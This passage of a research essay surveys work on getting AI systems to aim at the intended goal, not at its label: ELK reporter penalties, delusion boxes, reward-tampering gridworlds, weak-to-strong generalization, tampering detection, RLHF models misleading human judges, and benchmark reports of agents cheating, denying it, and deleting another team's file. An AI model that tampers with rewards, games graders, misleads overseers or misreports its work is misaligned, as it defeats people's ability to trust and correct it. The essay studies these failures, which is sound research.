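For the same reason, Christiano and colleagues chose to study a simulator that the reporter learns from scratch. In Yudkowsky's scene, the AI already models people, and the worry is that its goal concept will reuse that model. Designers might be able to prevent that, but if simulating people is simpler than translating, the reporter can still build its own model even if it can't use the existing one. Christiano and colleagues also point out that this case needs fewer assumptions, since it can arise whether or not the predictor has a model of people.

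### When the belief is settled first

The closest equivalent to Yudkowsky's ban in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is a penalty for using downstream variables. The predictor computes the footage last, after computing what happens to the diamond. The penalty grows with the amount of computation the predictor needs to produce the variables the reporter reads. It also counts the reporter's own computation, because otherwise the reporter could avoid the penalty by reading only the inputs and redoing the predictor's work itself.

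Suppose a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen, which rips some time later. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the theft takes place. The simulator can answer only after the predictor has computed whether the camera will show the rip, so its penalty is higher.

Now suppose the robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether the robber will take it. A reporter can save computation by answering "safe" as soon as it finds an argument either that the diamond will be safe or that people will believe it is. If this shortcut ever helps during training, the penalty rewards the behaviour it was meant to prevent.

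The same could happen at the pedestal if the AI hid a convincing plastic strawberry nearby, to use only if the real one failed to arrive. User2 would then be certain to believe that the pedestal held a real strawberry, even while nobody could say yet whether it would. The AI could therefore predict the belief before it could predict the strawberry, even though the strawberry comes first in the causal chain.

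The Alignment Research Center then offered prizes for better ideas in early 2022 and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describe several that limit what the reporter can read. Penalizing the reporter for each variable it reads fails in much the same way as the downstream penalty, because working out what people will believe sometimes takes fewer variables than working out what is true. Restricting the reporter to a fixed set of variables fails if the predictor doesn't always represent a given fact in the same variables.

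### A sandwich, a rock and a delusion box

Taylor and colleagues had earlier tried to identify the goal by what would follow from it. In their example an AI has to get a sandwich into a room. It has a camera and a scale, and a person presses a button when there is food. The designers first put a sandwich in the room themselves and record which state the AI takes the world to be in. Call this state G. A function φ summarises any state s as a short list of numbers, and the AI's score for a state is

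U(s) = −‖φ(s) − φ(G)‖.

The double bars stand for distance, so a state scores better the closer its summary is to that of G. The designers choose φ so that a simple rule can predict the AI's future observations from φ(s). The paper then compares three states:

- In state A, there is a real sandwich in the room.
- In state B, the AI has put a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale, and has tricked the person into pressing the button.
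- In state C, the AI has disconnected the camera and scale and connected itself to a "delusion box", a simulated world of its own making.

A and B produce the same observations at first, but if the AI moves the camera, it sees that B contains a sheet of paper. A summary that predicts future observations must therefore put A and B far apart. C is harder to distinguish from A, because the AI can program the box to show what it would have seen in A, no matter what it does next. The summary may then treat C and A as the same, so C gets the full score even though it has no sandwich.

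The proposed repair looks at the moment just before C, when the AI could still back out and see that there was no sandwich. Call that state C₋. Its summary should be far from that of A. By the triangle inequality,

‖φ(C₋) − φ(C)‖ ≥ ‖φ(C₋) − φ(A)‖ − ‖φ(C) − φ(A)‖.

If φ(C) is close to φ(A), the right-hand side is large, so the summary has to jump as the AI enters the box. Designers can forbid large jumps by requiring φ to change slowly. C must then stay close to C₋ and far from A.

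Taylor and colleagues called this worth exploring but had not formalised it. The proposal limits only the size of each step, so an AI that entered its delusion gradually might get past it. The score also gives the sandwich no more weight than anything else φ records about the room.

Sam Marks won a prize from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) for a similar idea, which was to penalise a reporter whose answers change abruptly when the world has changed only slightly. If a robber puts up a fake screen a little faster on each attempt, eventually the screen goes up between two camera frames. That attempt barely differs from the previous one, but the simulator's answer flips from "stolen" to "safe". ARC objected that the predictor's representation might not be smooth. If it stores facts as sentences, adding the word "not" barely alters the representation but greatly changes what it represents.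 Slow summaries have the same problem if they depend on such a representation.

### Gliders and the reason for a pattern

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) next proposed identifying an object as the usual reason for a pattern in the observations. *Finding gliders in the game of life* explains this with a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps. In the example, scientists who don't know the rules watch two sensors, A and B, 25 squares apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. If the two were independent, A would fire and B would follow exactly 100 steps later on 0.0001% of steps, but this happens on 0.01%, a hundred times as often. The scientists suppose that something travels from A to B, and they train a model to predict the sensor readings.

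They then search the model for an argument that accounts for the excess. One such argument might be that a glider occasionally forms by chance, meets no obstacles, and crosses both sensors. To test whether a glider caused a new pair of readings, they check whether each step of the argument holds in that case. The argument fails if one glider set off A and another set off B. Rarer causes may also contribute to the correlation, so the scientists consider every argument that accounts for at least, say, 99.9% of it in the training data. If any of these arguments doesn't apply to the new case, they treat the readings as possibly not caused by a glider.

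The post applies the method to Yudkowsky's strawberry. Strawberries have a characteristic shape, red colour, green stem, seeds and flavour, and these usually occur together for a reason. An object counts as a strawberry if its properties occur together for that same reason.

| Object on the plate | Does it count? | Why its properties occur together |
|---|---|---|
| Strawberry that a robot picked in a field | Yes, with a reservation | The usual reason |
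| Fake that looks and tastes right | No | Somebody designed it to imitate a strawberry |
| Atom-for-atom copy | No | A machine copied them |
| Berry from a plant with a synthesised copy of a strawberry's genome | No | Somebody copied the genes |
| Field strawberry, smashed and then rebuilt | No | Somebody put them back together |

However, the argument may include too much of the object's history. A "glider gun", a pattern that produces one glider after another, makes real gliders, but an argument based on gliders forming by chance doesn't cover them. Robot deliveries could fail the test in the same way if all the examples involved people. ARC hoped to solve this by looking for the latest common cause of the observations, which would be the glider itself rather than whatever produced it, but wasn't sure this would work.

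The post's author at first thought that rejecting a perfect copy was a flaw, but came to see it as correct. A person who asks an AI for transport doesn't want it to kill them and create a replica at the destination. This strictness is less appealing for strawberries, where it resembles the farm rule's rejection of fruit from a laboratory.

The method has an advantage for the pointing problem because it learns the concept from regularities in the observations, not from button presses. If User2 presses the button by accident, that doesn't change why redness and seeds go together. But fakes in the training data still matter. ARC's threshold for strawberries is 99.9999%, so fakes that pass every test must account for less than about one part in a million of the correlation.

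### Where the work stands

*Competing with sampling* describes how the Alignment Research Center (ARC) moved in 2025 to the more basic problem of finding a better way than random sampling to understand what a neural network does. Sampling means running the network on many inputs and counting the results, which is a poor way to find rare but catastrophic behaviour. ARC wants to use the network's weights instead to estimate how often such behaviour occurs. It has an algorithm that does better than sampling for a simple type of network with random weights.

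Progress on the glider method itself has been slower. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls the general approach mechanistic anomaly detection, which means noticing when an output looks good for an unusual reason. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and it is "mostly on the back burner".

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he writes that he still expects explanations of regularities to help developers define training objectives in terms of what causes those regularities. But he has spent little time on this lately because he thinks the main bottleneck will be finding the explanations. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

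The *Mike's-Eye View* post also distinguishes making the world good from making the user think it is good, and calls this a real technical problem that ARC's tools would have to handle. The problem arises when an AI is meant to leave hard questions to its user's future judgement, because the AI could influence that judgement. ARC has not yet worked out how to train such an AI, and the post says it will probably be years before anyone there can test a method.

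## What trained models have learned from imperfect labels

A fair test of the pointing problem needs more than a few wrong labels. As in the toy version Yudkowsky proposed, the labeller should err in regular ways, the learner should be able to affect the label, and new options should become available after training. If any of these conditions is missing, a learner may do well for reasons that would not help it with the pedestal task.

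Arbital's *Environmental goals* turns the idea into a small formal problem, with an apricot on a plate instead of a strawberry. At each time t, the problem has these variables:

- E₁ to Eₙ describe the environment, and E₁ is 1 when there is a real apricot on the plate.
- S is what the agent's camera shows.
- R is the reward, which stands for an observer pressing a button.
- A is the agent's action.

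During training, the designers restrict A so that the agent can change only E₁ to Eₘ. The remaining variables stay at zero, and while they do,

R = E₁.

The reward therefore arrives exactly when there is an apricot. Once the designers lift the restriction, some of the newly available changes produce a reward without an apricot, and they are easier than growing or fetching one. Arbital predicts that an agent trained by ordinary methods will make apricots at first and switch to the easier rewards later.

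To pass, the agent must keep producing apricots and get better at it as its options grow, which rules out an agent that stops learning. The agent must also be able to interfere with every part of its camera picture, or it could pass by pursuing a picture that happens never to mislead. Designers may add a second signal, Q, to flag fake rewards early on, but they must later switch it off. Yudkowsky suspected that an agent trained this way might learn only to avoid tampering with the reward. If somebody else tampered with the button, the agent might no longer aim at apricots.

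Nobody had tried the problem when Arbital published it. Later experiments contain parts of it.

| Experiment | Regular mistakes in the labels? | Can the learner act on the label? | New options after training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks and diamonds (2019) | No | Yes | No |
| Strong models taught by weak ones (2023) | Yes | No | No |
| "Quirky" language models (2023) | Yes | No | Only harder questions |
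| Measurement tampering (2023) | Yes, outside a trusted set | No, researchers wrote the tampering into the data | Yes |
| Training on human approval (2024) | Yes | Only by persuading the judge | No |

### An agent that can rewrite its reward

*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (Everitt, Kumar and Hutter) describes an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds on a grid. Its user wants diamonds in a goal area. Words on the grid set the rule for what earns reward, and the agent can push those too. Because there are more rocks than diamonds, the agent earns the most reward by changing the rule and then collecting rocks. A standard reinforcement learning agent quickly learned to do this, and it collected more reward but far fewer diamonds than a modified agent.

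The modified agent judges its plans by the rule in force when it makes them. By that rule, collecting rocks is a poor plan, so the agent does not change the word. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) explained why with causal diagrams. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a causal path from one of the agent's actions to its reward. The modified agent's next action cannot change the rule it is already using, so no such path passes through the rule.

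This solves only part of the strawberry problem, because the modified agent already had the right concept. The researchers trained separate estimates of how many diamonds and how many rocks would reach the goal area. The words on the grid determined which estimate the agent used, so accidentally moving a word could switch it to rocks. User2's button gives an AI no such rule to look up. The plastic strawberry is closer to a case where a reward function receives corrupted information about the world, which Everitt and colleagues treat as a separate problem with its own solutions.

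### Do stronger learners copy more mistakes?

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) put a small language model in User2's place. They trained it on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on the results, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained the large model on correct labels as well. They measured the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

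share recovered = (student − teacher) / (student with correct labels − teacher).

A student that copies its teacher exactly recovers 0% of the performance gap, and one that does as well as it would have with correct labels recovers 100%. On 22 language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even from very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. When predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

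The students did copy some of their teachers' mistakes, but the larger students copied fewer. This is a problem for Yudkowsky's argument. If greater ability makes a learner more likely to adopt the labeller's concept, the larger students should have copied more mistakes, and they had more than enough capacity to do so.

Burns and colleagues suggested that human teachers might be different because a superhuman AI will probably have a very good representation of human behaviour, whereas their students may never have learned to represent a smaller model's errors. The students may therefore have lacked the 20-bit shortcut open to an AI that already models User2. With unlimited data, a student trained this way should also imitate its teacher perfectly. Even within a single pass through the data, students much larger than their teachers often improved and then got worse as they began to fit the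 mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the share recovered by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires the correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a 2025 paper, also gives theoretical reasons not to train for too long.

Burns and colleagues partly countered the problem by rewarding students for being confident in their own predictions, even when these contradicted the labels. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median share recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) similarly proposes retraining students of biased teachers on the examples they are most confident about. Both methods depend on the student understanding the task better than its teacher does. That is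 plausible for strawberries, which any large model has read about, but less so for a task that nobody has done well.

Later theory helps reconcile the experiment with Yudkowsky's argument. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a student inherits the parts of its teacher's error that it can represent and may filter out the rest, so the most accurate teacher isn't always the best one. Mistakes that are hard to represent do little harm, but an AI that models people well could easily represent human mistakes, and Yudkowsky had such an AI in mind.

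It also matters whether label errors are random, like an occasional slip of the hand, or systematic, like those caused by a plastic strawberry that always fools User2. *Why Can Accurate Models Be Learned from Inaccurate Annotations?* (2025) notes that networks trained on inaccurate labels often come close to the accuracy of those trained on clean ones. But *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found a difference between the two kinds of error in image classifiers that score a picture for concepts such as "triangle" or "blue" before reaching a decision. When another AI model supplied the concept labels, its errors were correlated with particular activity inside the classifier, and training on them could distort the concept. Randomly flipped labels had almost no such correlation.

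None of these students had a button to press. Wrong labels may also do more harm in new circumstances. *Trust Functions* (2026) cites earlier evidence that confidently wrong labels can completely destabilise a student when the cases it meets differ from its training data. The paper proposes teaching the student when to trust its teacher.

### When every label is correct

A learner can also go wrong without any mistakes in its labels. In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to play a game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the end. It kept its skill at the game but pursued the wrong goal, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation.

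*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reproduced this in language models. In its training questions, the correct answer was always option A. Only correct answers were rewarded, but the models learned to choose the position instead of the answer. Their written reasoning also became less consistent with the option they chose. Further training with the answers in varied positions reversed the change, though unevenly. The models had learned an accidental feature of the examples, which is closer to "objects which come from strawberry farms" than to "whatever gets the button pressed".

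*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the general problem formally. Training is ambiguous between two goals if the same behaviour is optimal for both in every training situation. The paper proves that such training may produce an agent that pursues the unintended goal in new situations, but it doesn't establish how often this will happen.

Designers can try to include situations where the goals differ. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a second system that keeps searching for situations where the agent's reward falls furthest below the best possible, and reports that this reduces goal misgeneralisation. The approach suits the coin example because the reward is still correct after the coin moves. It would not help with a plastic strawberry that fools User2, because a situation that separates the two concepts would be mislabelled.

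### Finding the truth inside the model

A model that repeats a labeller's mistakes may still represent the right answers internally. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this by training models to answer correctly when a question contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". On addition problems, for example, the models learned to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high when the name was "Bob". The researchers trained eight models on each of 12 datasets, for a total of 96 quirky models.

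They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on Alice's questions. A probe could learn to detect either the correct answer or whatever the model was about to say, since the two always agreed for Alice. This is a small version of the choice between a direct translator and a human simulator. On Bob's questions, the probes usually detected the correct answer, especially those reading the middle layers. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts. When the researchers trained it only on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones, it still recovered 75%.

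The result is encouraging for anyone who hopes to find "real strawberry" inside a model that answers like User2. However, the researchers had also trained each model to answer correctly for Alice, which rewarded keeping track of the truth. An AI that learned only from User2 would not get that training. The name "Bob" also marked every case in which the model would answer wrongly. That may have helped a detector of unusual internal activity distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's, which it did with an AUROC of 0.95. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

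A network that has memorised its wrong labels may still treat them differently from right ones. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) examined networks after they had fitted 99–100% of their wrong labels. A score computed from the trained network still separated the wrong labels from the right ones with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.96. So the fact that a network predicts its labels accurately, mistakes included, does not show that it has merged the thing meant with the label used to indicate it.

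Other researchers have since looked for knowledge that a model is trained to withhold. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it, then recovered the word by questioning the model and by examining its internal activity. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona inside the model to report what the model knows. But a secret word is much easier to check than a belief about the world that no person can verify, and checking such beliefs is the hard part of the pedestal problem.

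### Detecting the fakes

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) includes the cases that appear only after training. Each of its four datasets has a trusted part, where several measurements always agree with the truth, and an untrusted part, where the measurements are sometimes all positive even though the desired outcome did not occur. The task is to distinguish these cases, the counterparts of a plastic strawberry, from real successes without seeing any correct labels for the untrusted part.

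One dataset consists of short programs in which a robber may remove a diamond from a vault, and three measurements check for a diamond's shine, hardness and name. Its training set has 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones, 10% of which are fakes. The other datasets contain stories about an AI that has to make a profit, modified texts, and programs that may pass their tests without being correct.

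One of the more successful methods looks for cases where the measurements disagree. If two sensors report a diamond and the third does not, somebody may have tried to tamper and partly failed. A probe trained to recognise such cases can look for signs of tampering when all the measurements agree. This worked best on the stories, though far from perfectly. Some simpler methods did worse than guessing on the stories because they ranked the fakes above the real successes. On the vault programs, four methods beat the simple ones, but the paper gives conflicting accounts of how close they came to a probe trained on the true answers. No method made much progress on the possibly incorrect programs, the most realistic of the four sets.

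Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering into the data themselves, so no AI had chosen it or had any reason to hide it. A capable AI might leave fewer failed attempts at tampering for a probe to learn from.

### People who can be persuaded

The experiment closest to the plastic strawberry used human judges. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers usually train a reward model to predict people's ratings and then train a language model to score well with it. Their models answered questions about long passages or wrote programs. The researchers made a program's reward depend on whether it passed the two simplest tests, to imitate how people check code.

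The researchers then asked people to judge outputs from before and after this training. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. They approved the trained models' outputs more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but those outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The share of wrong outputs that they approved rose sharply.

| Task | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
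|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model made for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read. A probing method had detected flawed code from a deliberately sabotaged model with an AUROC of 99.3%, but it did little better than chance on the trained models. Models trained on actual correctness misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward made the other models more misleading.

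But a later examination of the code casts doubt on much of this. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an ICLR Blogposts article by Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll, reports that the reward models for the question task never saw the passage. The language model saw only the beginning of the passage, which in 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. It could hardly learn to answer correctly, so the best way to earn reward was to sound convincing.

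Fluri and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original, it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two versions. In the programming task, the set-up had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

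Their criticism means that the original experiment shows what training can do when neither the learner nor the labeller has access to the thing meant. The reward models judged a description of the strawberry without seeing it, whereas User2 at least looks at the pedestal. When both learner and labeller had access, learning the task was the better way to earn reward, at least in the one version that Fluri and colleagues reran. They do not dispute that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead, and they think the risk is plausible for future models.

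### Cheating by current models

Today's AI agents can often affect their own scores, which the models in most of the earlier experiments could not do. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, distinguishes two ways agents cheat in its evaluations. In solution contamination, the agent obtains an answer it was not supposed to have. In grader gaming, it exploits a weakness in the scoring, much like the robot at the button. An agent that looks up the answer uses forbidden means but may still deliver the intended result.

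The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It reports a cheating rate for each of 20 models, which is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, had a rate of 8.0%. The seven lowest rates all belonged to models from OpenAI and Anthropic (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

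So greater capability doesn't have to lead to a high rate of cheating, since GPT-6.2 Astra is among the most capable models available. But the rates include only cheating that Gray Swan could recognise. If an agent faked a result well enough to fool the evaluators as well, the run would count as honest.

We also can't tell from the rates which goal concept a model has learned. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a program, and the agent makes the tests pass without repairing it. It may have learned that passing the tests is the task. Or it may understand what the user wants and pursue the score anyway, as in Wentworth's disagreement with Ngo about knowing and caring. Training may also have strengthened a habit of taking shortcuts, as Turner's account of reward would suggest, without giving the agent any goal about tests. Some cases may just be carelessness. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios,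 according to Faisal, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file another team was using.

Changing the circumstances can help separate these explanations. An agent that pursues the score should stop cheating if it comes to believe cheating loses points, while one that cheats from habit may continue. An agent with the wrong concept should report success even when it answers as honestly as it can. Højmark and colleagues' work on what o3 believed its grader rewarded is a test of the first kind, and it doesn't depend on whether the model's reports are true.

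Models' reports about their own behavior can be unreliable. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. A model might falsely deny cheating because it represents what it did and conceals it, or because it is a human simulator and the evidence would have convinced a person that it was honest.

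Even a model's reasoning may not show why it gave a particular answer in training. Suppose the reasoning distinguishes the answer the model thinks its grader expects from the one it believes is right, and the model gives the expected one. It has not simply confused the two, but it may be seeking the reward, following a habit or trying to keep training from changing its values.
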